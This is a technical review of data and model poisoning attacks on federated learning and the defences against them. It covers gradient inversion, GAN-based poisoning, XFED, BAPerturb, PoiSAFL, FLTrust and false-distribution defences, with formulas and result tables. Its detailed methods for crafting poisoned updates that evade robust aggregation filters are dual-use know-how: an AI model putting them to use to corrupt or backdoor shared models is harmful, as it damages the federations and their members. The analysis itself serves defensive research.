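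A false mix of 40% cats, 20% dogs and 40% birds would give a smaller bound here than the true global mix, because it lies at a distance of exactly 0.5 from all three clients. This is partly because the bound uses the largest distance. The proof would also work with the average distance, which is 0.5 for both mixes. On either measure, knowing the true mix doesn't remove the error. To remove it, the attackers would have to simulate each client separately, and they can learn little about individual clients from the global model.

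The error may not hurt the attackers much. Simulated clients all draw from one pool, so their updates are more alike than those of real clients, and robust rules probably filter poisoned updates more strictly in the simulation than in reality. Li and colleagues found that most attacks worked better when clients were heterogeneous, which they attribute to the greater variation among honest updates. A policy trained in the simulation might therefore be more cautious than necessary.

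### Results under Krum and clipped median

The main experiments used MNIST, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Ten randomly selected clients took part in each of 1,000 rounds. The attackers shared 200 real images. In the heterogeneous version, about half of each client's images showed one digit and the rest were spread evenly over the other nine. The server used either Krum or a median taken after clipping long updates.

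Under Krum, accuracy fell to about 10% soon after the attack began, which is no better than guessing. Under the clipped median it averaged around 50%. Three older attacks did considerably less damage in both cases, though two of them had access to the honest clients' updates. The advantage of planning ahead showed under the clipped median around round 200, when the server happened to select five malicious clients at once. Accuracy dropped under every attack, but it recovered quickly under the older ones and stayed low under the learned policy.

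The estimated distribution contributed only a small part of this. In a test with somewhat milder heterogeneity, Li and colleagues ran the attack with and without the reconstructed examples. With them, accuracy stayed below 10%. Without them, when the attackers simulated the federation from their own 200 images, accuracy still collapsed and later recovered to at most 20%. Both versions made the model useless and outperformed the older attacks.

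A third version tested the reconstruction more severely. Its attackers had 200 unlabelled images and used them only to train the noise remover, so every labelled example in the simulation came from gradient inversion. This attack also did better than the older ones, which shows that the reconstructed examples were good enough for the simulation, even though the attackers' real images would have worked nearly as well.

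The set-up probably understates what an attacker could gain from an estimate. Li and colleagues spread the malicious clients evenly across the ten client groups, each of which favoured a different digit, so the attackers' 200 images together should have contained about 20 of each digit, close to the global mix. Attackers whose own data were all ones and sevens would have had much more to learn from the global model, but Li and colleagues did not test this case.

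The attack still worked with eight malicious clients out of 100, but not with seven. Eight percent is far above the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered a practical limit for attackers who alter updates on phones. In a federation of 20 hospitals, 8% would be about two members.

### Harder images and a server with its own data

The appendix covers other image collections and a stronger defence, but the attackers skipped the reconstruction in the hardest tests.

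| Data | Server's rule | Real images held by attackers | Reconstruction used | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 classes | Krum | 200 | Yes | about 10% |
| MNIST, 10 classes | Clipped median | 200 | Yes | about 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 classes | Krum | 200 | Yes | about 10% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | Krum | 500 | Yes | about 2% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Krum | 500 | No | about 10% |
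| EMNIST, 47 classes | FLTrust, attackers know the server's data | 5,000 | No | about 50% |

The researchers did not reconstruct CIFAR-10 images because it would have taken too long on their equipment. They add that the best inversion methods of the time either could not reconstruct large batches of these images accurately or had no published code. The 500 real images were enough without reconstruction. The experiments therefore give no evidence that attackers can estimate the distribution of colour photographs by reconstructing them, but they suggest that attackers with a few hundred representative images don't need to.

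FLTrust is a defence in which the server keeps a small dataset of its own, which in this test had 100 images. The server computes an update from these images and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction. An attack without access to the images had little effect when they had the global mix of classes, but it did substantial, though unstable, damage when the server drew 30% of them from one of the 47 classes. The defender therefore also benefits from knowing the global distribution.

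Li and colleagues also had the server add a little random noise to the global model before sending it to the clients. The reconstructed images got worse, but on MNIST the attack still outperformed the other attacks. A follow-up, *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning*, applies the same idea to backdoors, with the attacker building the simulator from its local data and common knowledge of the system.

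### Newer methods of gradient inversion

Gradient inversion has improved much since 2022. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses ideas from error-correcting codes to recover images exactly instead of searching for similar ones. From a single gradient of an honestly trained network, the attack recovered 94 to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, together with their labels. Earlier single-round methods of this kind recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the network's weights. With that control, the new attack recovers more than 90% of the images in batches of several hundred.

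This matters for a malicious client because, under plain averaging with one step each, several clients' batches act as one large batch. Four clients with 32 images each would produce a gradient for 128 images, which the passive attack can handle. The ten clients in the experiments by Li and colleagues would produce a gradient for 1,280 images, well beyond what that attack can handle. The version for larger batches does not help, because it requires choosing the weights that the server sends to everyone, which a malicious client can't do. Averaging over clients may offer little protection in a small federation that shares single gradients, and much more in a large one.

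Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) state in *Learning To Invert* that gradient inversion attacks remain effective under secure aggregation. They train a network on auxiliary images to turn gradients directly into pictures. In their CIFAR-10 tests, however, the attacker received a gradient combined from only one or four clients, with one image per client. These conditions are very different from those a malicious phone would face in a round of 1,000 clients.

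Local training also makes reconstruction harder, because the update mixes gradients from a series of changing models. An attacker can replay the whole local training for every guess, which is slow, or treat all the steps as one, which was five times faster for Xu and colleagues when clients took eight steps. *NL-SME* (2025) takes a middle course, matching gradients at two states of the model without replaying the steps. A malicious client in a typical federation has to deal with batches as well as local training, and *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) describes even an ordinary small batch as significantly harder to reconstruct than a single example, because the examples' contributions add together.

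The server has a much easier task and can use inversion for defence. In *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2024), the server reconstructs examples from each client's update and checks how closely they resemble the client's earlier data and the data reconstructed from the global model. It uses reinforcement learning to decide how much weight to give each client. This assumes that an honest client's data should look stable over time. But the server has to reconstruct its clients' private data, which secure aggregation would prevent.

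### Generative networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are another way to imitate other clients' data. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish these from real ones. The two train against each other until the generated images look realistic. This normally requires real examples, which an attacker lacks for classes it doesn't hold. But the global model has learned from every client's data, so if the attacker builds the discriminator from it, the generator can learn to produce images that the model classifies as, say, a seven.

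*Poisoning attack in federated learning using generative adversarial nets* (2019) introduced an attack in which the attacker behaves honestly at first while training a GAN to imitate typical examples from other clients. It then uses the generated images to make poisoned updates and scales these up. The global model ended up more than 80% accurate on both its normal task and the attacker's. *PoisonGAN* likewise uses the global model, as it changes from round to round, to help generate its samples.

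Unlike the methods that infer class proportions, a GAN trained in this way can show what a typical seven looks like, but not how many sevens the clients hold. Gradient inversion captures some of both, because its artificial images and labels must together account for an observed change in the model. An attacker could in principle combine a GAN with an estimate of the class proportions. This would help client C, for example, which has no photographs of cats. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) fills such gaps with a GAN that generates the digits missing from the attacker's data. The attacker then gives these digits false labels to damage the global model.

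Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* that imitating other clients' data added little to a simple attack that changes the labels of chosen classes. They tested the attack with and without extra images generated by PoisonGAN. With 30% of clients malicious, the extra images changed the accuracy loss by between −0.25 and +1.4 percentage points across five image collections. The test was limited because the generated images added only 10% to each attacker's data and the underlying attack was weak. Without these images, the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 76.28% to 72.85%.

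Sun and colleagues' own attack, VagueGAN, trains a GAN on the malicious client's own data and does not try to learn about other clients. It deliberately limits the GAN's quality so that the images keep the general character of the originals but contain harmful noise. On Mini-ImageNet, with similar data at every client and 30% of clients malicious, VagueGAN reduced accuracy from 49.25% to 29.35%, while false labels plus PoisonGAN reduced it to 41.40%. The comparison favours VagueGAN because it corrupts every class, while the other attack changes the labels of only some. Adding ordinary random noise to the attackers' images still reduced accuracy to 36.17%, so an attacker who only wants a less accurate model can do considerable damage without knowing anything about other clients' data.

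A single setting, $\kappa$, determines how closely VagueGAN's images follow the attacker's data. Sun and colleagues derive that at the optimum the density of generated images is $(1-\kappa)/(1+\kappa)$ times that of the real ones. This cannot be right for their choice of $\kappa = 0.2$, because the generated density would be two thirds of the real density everywhere, and each density must integrate to one. The evidence linking $\kappa$ to the strength of the attack therefore comes from the experiments.

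The generated images are also too uniform, which makes the attack detectable. A client that keeps training on similar artificial images sends models that vary little from round to round. Sun and colleagues reduced each client's models to two dimensions and measured the models' average distance from that client's centre. In a test with 20 clients, the distance was 0.9 to 1.4 for the four that stood out as malicious and 3.3 to 8.3 for the rest.

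## Imitating honest updates without knowing the data

Li and colleagues' attackers reconstructed other clients' data to rehearse their attack. But the server judges updates without seeing any client's data, so an attacker who just needs harmful updates to pass may need to know only the usual length, variation and rough direction of honest updates. The distribution of these updates depends on that of the data, but very different data can produce updates of similar size and spread.

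### A shift within the honest spread

Suppose five honest clients each propose a change to one weight, and two attackers then both propose 0.4.

| Clients' data | Honest changes | Mean | Standard deviation | Median with the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| Different | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.6 |

When the clients' data are similar, the attackers' value of 0.4 is more than four standard deviations below the honest mean, and a server could safely discard it. When the data differ, 0.4 is only about one standard deviation below the mean, and the honest client at 0.2 is further out. A server that discarded outliers would therefore discard that client before the attackers. The attackers also do more harm when the data differ, pulling the median down to 0.6 instead of 0.9.

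A real update has many weights, which makes hiding easier. If honest updates vary independently in each of $d$ weights, with standard deviation $\sigma$, two of them are typically $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. An update $z\sigma$ below the mean in every weight is typically $\sigma\sqrt{(1+z^2)d}$ from an honest one. With $z = 0.5$, it is about 21% closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, so Krum might well select it. When updates are averaged, the honest clients' deviations largely cancel, but the attackers' add up because they are all in the same direction. Weights in a real network don't vary independently, so these distances are only an illustration.

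### What the attacker has to see

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg introduced this kind of shift in *A Little Is Enough* (2019). For each weight, the attacker calculates the mean and standard deviation of the clients' updates and moves the mean by a small multiple of the standard deviation. Later accounts disagree about whose updates the attacker uses. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) and *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describe an attacker that sees every honest update, while *DISBELIEVE* (Joshi, Upadhya and colleagues, 2023) describes one that uses only the updates of clients it controls. The difference matters because clients don't normally see one another's updates.

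Min-Max and Min-Sum, two attacks from 2021, limit the whole poisoned update's distance from honest updates instead of the shift in each weight. Min-Max keeps the distance to every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates, while Min-Sum limits the sum of the squared distances. An attacker who can't see honest updates can produce substitutes by training on its own real data. The Fang attack (2020) also uses knowledge of the server's aggregation rule.

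Joshi and colleagues measure the spread using only the attacker's own clients. The attacker starts from the average of its clients' models, trains a model to make more errors, and stops when that model's distance from the average reaches the largest distance between any two of the clients' models. In tests with ten clients, three or four of them malicious, this reduced the global model's performance on medical images by up to 28%. However, the estimate of the spread is based on very few clients and would be too small if their data were alike.

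Other attacks need only the global models, not training data. In MPAF (2022), the attacker registers fake clients whose updates all pull the global model towards another, inaccurate model. PoisonedFL (2025) also uses fake clients, and keeps their updates pointing the same way from round to round so the damage builds up. In both attacks, a server that verifies its clients may detect the fakes.

### XFED

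Mouri and colleagues designed XFED for compromised clients that never communicate with each other. Each client has its own data and the global models it has received, but doesn't know the server's aggregation rule. It first trains honestly to get an update $u$. It then estimates from recent global models how far it can deviate without standing out.

Let $\delta^s = w^s - w^{s-1}$ be the change in the global model in round $s$. For each weight $j$, the client takes the median $m_j$ of the recent changes and the median distance $a_j$ of those changes from $m_j$. Medians are less sensitive than averages to a few unusual rounds. The allowed deviation and the poisoned update are

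$$\mu = \|m + \lambda a\|, \qquad u_{\text{poisoned}} = u - \mu\,\frac{u}{\|u\|} = \left(1 - \frac{\mu}{\|u\|}\right)u,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how aggressive the attack is. If $u$ has length 1 and $\mu$ is 3, the poisoned update has length 2 and points backwards. The paper is inconsistent about what $u$ means. In its formulas, $u$ is the client's full set of trained weights, and the attack would pull them towards zero. Its description of pushing the model backwards fits the change in weights better.

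The size of the global change is an imperfect guide to the spread of honest updates. Without attackers, the two federations in the table above have the same average change, 1.0, but the spread is four times as large in one as in the other. Mouri and colleagues acknowledge that they are estimating only a plausible scale, not the largest distance between honest updates. A rough scale seems to be enough. On MNIST, against a defence called SignGuard, the attack reduced the model's accuracy by 24 percentage points with $\lambda = 0$, 81 with $\lambda = 4$ and only 5 with $\lambda = 100$. Values between 3 and 7 worked about equally well. The client also needs little history, since the last four changes worked about as well as the last 36.

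The experiments covered MNIST, EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, shopping records in 100 classes, and motion-sensor data from 30 people's phones. In the main tests, 30 to 200 clients took part in every round and 20% of them were malicious. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost on two of the datasets, alongside the loss from the most damaging older attack tested against each rule.

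| Server's rule | MNIST, XFED | MNIST, best older attack | CIFAR-10, XFED | CIFAR-10, best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 85.2 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Median | 12.2 | 14.3 | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 21.3 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 11.9 | 21.9 | 22.4 |
| Clipped clustering | 80.1 | 23.6 | 63.2 | 20.1 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 16.9 |
| FreqFed | 80.9 | 35.2 | 29.9 | 17.2 |
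| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 4.5 | 53.6 | 52.2 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 9.4 |

On these two collections, an older attack did more damage than XFED under the median, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, although Mouri and colleagues claim that XFED outperforms the older attacks in almost all cases. XFED's large leads are mostly against defences that remove whole updates that look suspicious, such as clipped clustering, which sorts the updates into two groups and keeps the larger. These defences leave an update intact if it doesn't look like an outlier. The median and trimmed mean work on each weight separately, so they can remove some of the harmful changes even when the update as a whole looks normal.

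Clients had similar data in all the main tests except the one with motion sensors, so honest updates should have been fairly alike. When the researchers made the clients' data more uneven, the attack did about as much damage as before on MNIST. It did less damage on the shopping records, but the model was also less accurate there without the attack, so it had less accuracy to lose.

XFED also worked in simulations with 10,000 and 50,000 clients, of which the server selected 1% per round. These results assume that every client receives every global model. If only the selected clients did, a given client would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving the models from any two consecutive rounds. Attackers who cooperate could pool the models they receive, but XFED's attackers by definition don't cooperate.

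If the infected devices don't need to communicate, the attacker doesn't need a central command server that defenders could find and shut down. The attack still needs just as many devices, though. Mouri and colleagues suggest that malware could spread to enough phones, and on MNIST 5% of clients were enough to defeat several defences. Even the lowest share they tested, 1%, is a hundred times the share Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical for attackers who alter updates on phones.

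### Attackers' own clients, stale models and invented images

XFED estimates what is normal from the global model alone. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents BAPerturb, an attack that also uses the gradients of the clients the attacker controls. BAPerturb treats the previous round's global gradient as the centre of what the server will accept, then picks one of these clients' honest gradients near the edge of the acceptable region and flips the signs of some of its entries. It has one version for rules that reject everything beyond a boundary and another for rules that gradually reduce an update's weight.

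The researchers tested BAPerturb on three image datasets with 1,000 or 3,400 clients, 10% of them selected per round. They say only that fewer than half of the clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, the model's error rate rose to 90%, no better than guessing, under seven of the 13 aggregation rules. Two defences, FLAME and RoseAgg, kept the error rate below 20% on all three datasets. But FLAME was among the weaker defences against XFED, so a defence that works against one attack may fail against another, or even in a different set-up.

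*PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) exploits delays in semi-asynchronous training, where the server doesn't wait for slow clients but combines, at regular intervals, whatever updates have arrived. Some updates therefore start from an old global model, and the server has to tolerate the resulting differences. *PoiSAFL* uses this tolerance as the attacker's limit. The attacker keeps an old model from one of its own fast clients for comparison. The poisoned model may be at most 0.8 times as far from the current global model as this old model is, and its error on the attacker's data may be at most 2.5 times the old model's.

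To stay within these limits, the attacker first trains a model to misclassify everything. It then trains a second model partly on correct labels and partly to copy the first, so that the second remains confident and fairly accurate. If the second model is still too far away, the attacker scales down its weights. With 60 clients, 20% of them malicious, PoiSAFL lowered the global model's accuracy by 8 to 78 percentage points, depending on the data and the defence. On Fashion-MNIST with similar data at every client, accuracy under the median defence fell by 59 points, compared with at most 7 under the older attacks. Some older attacks did more damage against a defence called FLARE. On CIFAR-10, for example, one lowered accuracy by 46 points, while PoiSAFL lowered it by 22.

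PoiSAFL outperforms older attacks partly because its malicious clients send an update in every round, however slow their devices are supposed to be. The malicious clients in the older attacks kept their normal speeds and missed some rounds, which Pang and colleagues give as one reason those attacks were weak. A comparison with equal participation would show more clearly how much imitating stale models contributes.

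Huang and colleagues removed the need for training data. Their attacker knows only the number of classes and the global models. Sending random weights didn't work, because Multi-Krum accepted only 3% of such updates on Fashion-MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10. The attacker therefore invents images and trains on them. One version of the attack makes images that the global model finds equally likely to belong to any class. The other makes images that the model is sure don't belong to a chosen class, and labels them as that class. To avoid standing out, the attacker adds a term to the error it minimises:

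$$L_d = \|w - w^t\| - \|w^t - w^{t-1}\|.$$

As printed, this term only keeps the poisoned model close to the current one. Huang and colleagues say that it makes the update about as long as the last change in the global model, but $\|w^t - w^{t-1}\|$ is constant while the attacker trains $w$, so it doesn't affect the gradient.

They tested 100 clients with moderately different data, 20 of them malicious, and selected ten per round. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 50% without attack or defence and between 12.5 and 24.7% when the attacks were run against four robust rules. The rules themselves cause some of that drop, since the median gave low accuracy here even without an attack. Comparing attacks under the same rule avoids this problem. On Fashion-MNIST under Multi-Krum, the better data-free version reduced accuracy to 52.6%, while Min-Max, which has access to honest updates, reduced it to 67.3%.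 On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Min-Max was much more effective under the median, reducing accuracy to 43.4%, compared with 65.1% for the data-free attack. Seeing honest updates can therefore help an attacker, but it isn't necessary.

### What hiding the class proportions would leave visible

None of these attacks uses the global class proportions, so keeping the proportions secret would not stop them. XFED and the data-free attack also rely on information that is hard to withhold, because clients need the global model to train. An attacker who only wants to know how far the model usually moves doesn't have to infer the class proportions from its changes.

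The data still matter indirectly, because XFED, BAPerturb and PoiSAFL all start from models or gradients that the attacker's clients computed from their own data. If those clients hold an unusual mix of classes, even their honest updates may look suspicious, although many other clients' updates would too in a heterogeneous federation.

But these attacks aim to make the global model less accurate, while the evidence that attackers gain from matching the class proportions concerns backdoors. (Two of the papers report an "attack success rate", but they calculate it from the model's overall accuracy, not from triggered inputs.) An update of normal length may pass the server's filter but plant a backdoor that works poorly, and Zawad and colleagues found that the attackers' class mix affected how well the backdoor worked. Hiding the class proportions could therefore hinder a backdoor attacker even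 if it does nothing against attacks on accuracy.

An attacker could plausibly combine the two approaches by training on triggered examples while limiting the length of the update. Matching the class proportions would then help the backdoor work, and imitating honest updates would help get the attacker's update accepted. The experiments with XFED, BAPerturb, PoiSAFL and the data-free attack don't test this combination, so they don't show how much an attacker would lose by not knowing the proportions.

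### Defences with reference data

FLTrust, which uses a small dataset on the server, was the most reliable defence against XFED, but its success again depended on the mix of classes in that dataset. On the shopping records, Mouri and colleagues raised one class's share of the server's 100 examples from 10 to 90%. Accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9 to 60.2%, and the damage from XFED rose from 8.8 to 17.1 points. For servers without such data, they recommend Multi-Krum, provided fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

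Huang and colleagues designed a defence, REFD, against their own data-free attacks. The server runs each client's model on a reference dataset and checks whether its predictions favour one class or have low confidence, the typical signs of the two versions of the attack. It combines both signs into a score and filters out suspicious updates. They report that accuracy with REFD stayed close to its level without attacks or defences. But REFD could mistake an honest client with very uneven data, such as client C, whose data is 90% birds, for an attacker.

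Four of the defences that Pang and colleagues tested against PoiSAFL use a trusted dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data, but the model still lost between 8 and 78 points under these defences. Pang and colleagues suggest comparing parts of each model instead of the whole, or limiting how many updates of each age the server combines. They tested neither, and warn that the first could exclude honest clients and the second could make the model less accurate.

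Hiding the global class proportions would also make good reference data harder to assemble. If the clients hide them from the server as well as from each other, the server cannot check whether its own data match them.

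## Withholding the global distribution or giving attackers a false one

Zawad and colleagues concluded from their backdoor experiments that a defender should protect the global data distribution. They proposed that the server could keep the distribution secret, give attackers a false one, or change the mix of data the model learns from by adding its own data or altering the clients' data. They tested only the false distribution for this purpose.

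Neither the clients nor the server normally receives the global class proportions, so withholding them makes a difference only where a federation would otherwise publish its class counts. Even there, its value depends on how inaccurate the attacker's next-best guess is. On balanced data such as CIFAR-10, an attacker who guesses that all classes have equal shares is exactly right.

An attacker with many clients can also pool their labels. Suppose 200 clients of equal size each hold five of ten equally common classes, chosen at random, which is roughly the heterogeneity Zawad and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. One client's class mix is at a distance of 1.0 from the global mix. That distance typically falls to about 0.1 when ten clients pool their data, and to about 0.005 when a hundred do. In the standard setup of those experiments, attackers controlled about half of all clients, so they could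 have estimated the global mix almost perfectly by counting their own examples.

Changing the global mix substantially would take a lot of skewed data. Zawad and colleagues suggest reserving extra data at the server, as in another of their defences, but that defence uses data with the global mix, and adding more of it would leave the proportions unchanged. The extra data would have to favour some classes over others. If the server added 10% to a balanced ten-class dataset, all in one class, an attacker matched to the old mix would be only 0.045 away from the new one. Raising that distance to 0.5 would require adding about 64% as much data as all the clients hold, again in one class, and the model would then learn from badly skewed data. An attacker who infers the proportions from changes in the global model would see the new mix anyway.

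Their other suggestion is to anonymise data with a generative network. The example they cite replaces people's faces with artificial ones. This changes the images but not their labels, so the distance between class proportions stays the same. Anonymising might still weaken an attack by making the attacker's images less like everyone else's, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

### The false-distribution experiment

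To test deception, Zawad and colleagues generated false class mixes at chosen distances from the true one and gave them to the attackers, who built their training data to match. The appendix reports these attack success rates:

| Task | Distance 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 91% | 45% | 33% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 33% | 23% | 18% |
| Sent140 | 100% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

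The main text and the appendix give different figures for what seems to be the same experiment. In the main text, a false distribution at a distance of about 0.8 reduced average attack success from about 80% to 46%. In the appendix, average success over the three tasks falls to 33% at a distance of 0.5 and would be about 20% at 0.8. Zawad and colleagues do not explain the difference. Both versions show a large fall, but the success rate at 0.8 is more than twice as high in the main text.

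Neither version tests whether deception works, because both assume that the attackers believe the false mix. Once the attackers copy it, the distance between the false and true distributions is the distance between their own data and the global data. The experiment therefore repeats the earlier comparison of attackers' class mixes and again finds that attackers do worse when their data match the global data poorly.

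Some of these matches are very poor. If positive and negative tweets are equally common in Sent140, a distance of 0.5 means that attackers had about 85% of one kind and 15% of the other, and a distance of 0.9 means about 97% and 3%. Attackers with such skewed data might do badly whatever the reason for the skew. With two classes, an obvious alternative to believing the server is also to use equal amounts of both.

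The table does help with a question left open by the earlier experiments, whether attackers far from the global mix fail only because they lack some classes. If the missing classes make up a share $m$ of the global data, the attacker gets as close as possible by holding the remaining classes in their global proportions, which gives

$$\chi^2_{\min} = \frac{1}{1-m} - 1 = \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

At a distance of 0.5, an attacker can therefore lack at most a third of the data, or three of ten equally common classes. If the backdoor never worked on the missing classes but worked as well as before on the others, and the attacker kept the target class, success on CIFAR-10 would fall from 84% to 56% at worst. It fell to 33%. On Sent140, if the dataset is balanced, attackers at 0.5 still had both classes. So entirely missing classes cannot explain the whole fall, although a shortage of examples in some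 classes still might.

### Attackers who check the disclosure

An experiment to measure the benefit of secrecy would have to compare attackers who know the true distribution with attackers who receive no information and either rely on their own data or assume equal shares. To measure what deception adds, it would also need attackers who receive a false distribution and can check it. The experiment by Zawad and colleagues appears to be the only published test of a false distribution as a defence, and it included neither attackers without information nor attackers who infer the true distribution.

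An attacker can sometimes easily check whether the disclosed distribution is false. Suppose the true mix is ten equal classes, but the server discloses a false mix, at a distance of 0.9 from the true one, with 38% of the data in one class and about 7% in each of the others. If clients' data are alike, a chi-squared test on 100 of the attacker's own examples would almost always reject the false mix. If clients' data differ, a single client cannot rely on this test, because its own mix may be further from the true mix than the false one is. An attacker could instead pool several clients' labels, or check whether the disclosed mix predicts the changes in the global model.

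A false distribution can help an attacker. Client C in the example federation has 90% birds and no cats, which puts it at a distance of 5.8 from the global mix of 60% cats, 28% dogs and 12% birds. Suppose the server falsely announces 30% cats, 40% dogs and 30% birds, which is 0.47 from the truth. If C believes this and finds some cat pictures, it gets much closer to the global mix. To avoid this, the defender would have to choose a false mix farther from the true one than the mix the attacker would otherwise use, but the defender doesn't know what the attacker would use. The defender would also need to know the true mix, or the false one might happen to be accurate.

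### What a false distribution costs honest clients

Honest clients can use the global class proportions too. A common way to correct for class imbalance is to weight each example's error in inverse proportion to how common its class is. In the example federation, correct weights would give cats, dogs and birds a third of the total influence each. Weights based on the false mix of 30%, 40% and 30% would give them about 65%, 23% and 13%, leaving the imbalance almost unchanged.

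The server cannot give the false distribution only to attackers, because it cannot identify them. It could withhold the true proportions and send clients only the correct class weights, but any client can invert the weights to recover the proportions. For example, if the weights for cats, dogs and birds are in the ratio 1 to 2.14 to 5, the proportions are 60%, 28% and 12%.

Some uses of the global distribution don't require sharing it with clients. A server might choose clients for each round so that their combined data resemble the global mix, or flag clients whose mix is unusual, as the system that compares Jensen-Shannon divergences does. The server needs accurate proportions for these uses, but it can easily withhold them from clients. Hiding the proportions from the server as well would be much harder.

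In a federation of hospitals, members may also want to know whether the training data resemble their own patients. A false distribution could lead a hospital with many cases of a rare disease to conclude wrongly that the global model was trained on enough of them. If the proportions were withheld instead, the hospital would at least know that it lacked this information.

### Cleaning updates and spacing out clients

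Zawad and colleagues also tested two defences that don't depend on what the attacker believes. In one, the server keeps a dataset with the global mix of classes and trains every client's model on it before combining the models. This further clean training is meant to weaken the trigger's effect, much as poisoned examples placed early in local training lose their effect by the end. In the other, each client has to wait a minimum number of rounds before the server selects it again, so that a backdoor has time to fade from the global model.

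| Task | No server training | Server training | Wait of 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 96% | 21% | 87% | 16% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76% | 26% | 83% | 23% | 11% |
| Sent140 | 100% | 36% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Training on the server's data reduced attack success about as much as the more distant false distributions did, without depending on deceiving the attackers. But the server's dataset was 10% the size of the total, or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. The server must also train every selected client's model in every round, which would be a heavy load with 1,000 phones. Zawad and colleagues note that secure aggregation would make training each client's model difficult. Training the combined model once per round would avoid both problems, but they don't report testing this or how the defence affects accuracy on ordinary inputs.

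Like other defences that use reference data, this one would be harder to use if clients hid their class proportions from the server. But collecting 5,000 representative images presumably reveals those proportions anyway.

The results for spacing are difficult to interpret. The CIFAR-10 setup uses up all its clients in ten rounds, so longer waits must have changed something else. FEMNIST has the same problem, with 17 of 179 clients per round. The Sent140 results are even harder to explain. Success was 100% with a minimum wait of ten rounds and 20% with a wait of 20 or 50, but if training really lasted only ten rounds, all three waits would have the same effect, since no client could take part twice.

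It is also unclear how spacing out each client's selections could work when there are many attackers. If half the clients are malicious and the server otherwise selects at random, malicious clients still take about half the places in each round, however long each one has to wait. Spacing should matter more for a single attacker. With 200 clients and 20 selected per round, random selection picks a given client every ten rounds on average. A minimum wait of 20 rounds would halve how often the attacker is selected, but it would also limit each round to about ten clients, so the attacker would have twice the weight in the rounds it joined.

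### FLTrust

FLTrust needs far less data at the server than the defence that retrains every model. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server only 100 clean examples. In each round the server trains on them to get its own update $\Delta_0$, and gives client $k$'s update $\Delta_k$ a trust score equal to their cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative:

$$T_k = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\langle \Delta_k, \Delta_0\rangle}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right).$$

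It then rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the average weighted by trust:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k T_k} \sum_k T_k\, \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\, \Delta_k.$$

An update's trust score depends only on its angle to the server's update, so multiplying a poisoned update by ten has no effect. An update at 60 degrees has a trust score of 0.5, and one at more than 90 degrees has no influence.

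Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on five image datasets and one motion-sensor dataset, with 20% of clients malicious and every client taking part in every round. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor attack that scaled up its updates succeeded 100% of the time under plain averaging, 96% under both the median and the trimmed mean, 7% under Krum and 2% under FLTrust. The model's error on ordinary inputs was 18% with FLTrust, compared with 16% for plain averaging without an attack. Cao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically to reduce accuracy under FLTrust, giving the attacker full knowledge of the server's and clients' updates. It raised the error only to 20%.

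The backdoor result is less general because the attack depended on scaling its updates by the number of clients, and FLTrust cancels that scaling. The attackers in Zawad and colleagues' experiments didn't scale their updates. A poisoned update of normal length that points in roughly the right direction would be a harder test.

The server's class mix decides which clients it trusts. The earlier example of the three animals gave the changes that each class would cause in three weights. If every client takes one step on its own data, the trust scores are as follows:

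| Client | Client's data | Server has the global mix | Server has equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% cats, 10% dogs | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| B | 20% cats, 70% dogs, 10% birds | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| C | 10% dogs, 90% birds | 0 | 0.49 |

All three clients are honest. With the true global mix, the server ignores C, which holds three quarters of the federation's birds. With equal shares instead, C becomes the most trusted client and A the least. A real network has many more weights, so the scores would probably be less extreme, but a correct global mix doesn't guarantee fair treatment for clients with rare classes.

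Cao and colleagues measured how far the server's data could differ from the global distribution by drawing a growing share of the server's 100 examples from one class. The table gives the model's error for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST with heterogeneous clients. The chi-squared distances are based on ten equally common classes, and "worst attack" means the highest error among four attacks on accuracy.

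| Share from one class | Distance | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, worst attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.11 | 5% | 7% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 1.0 | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 2.8 | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
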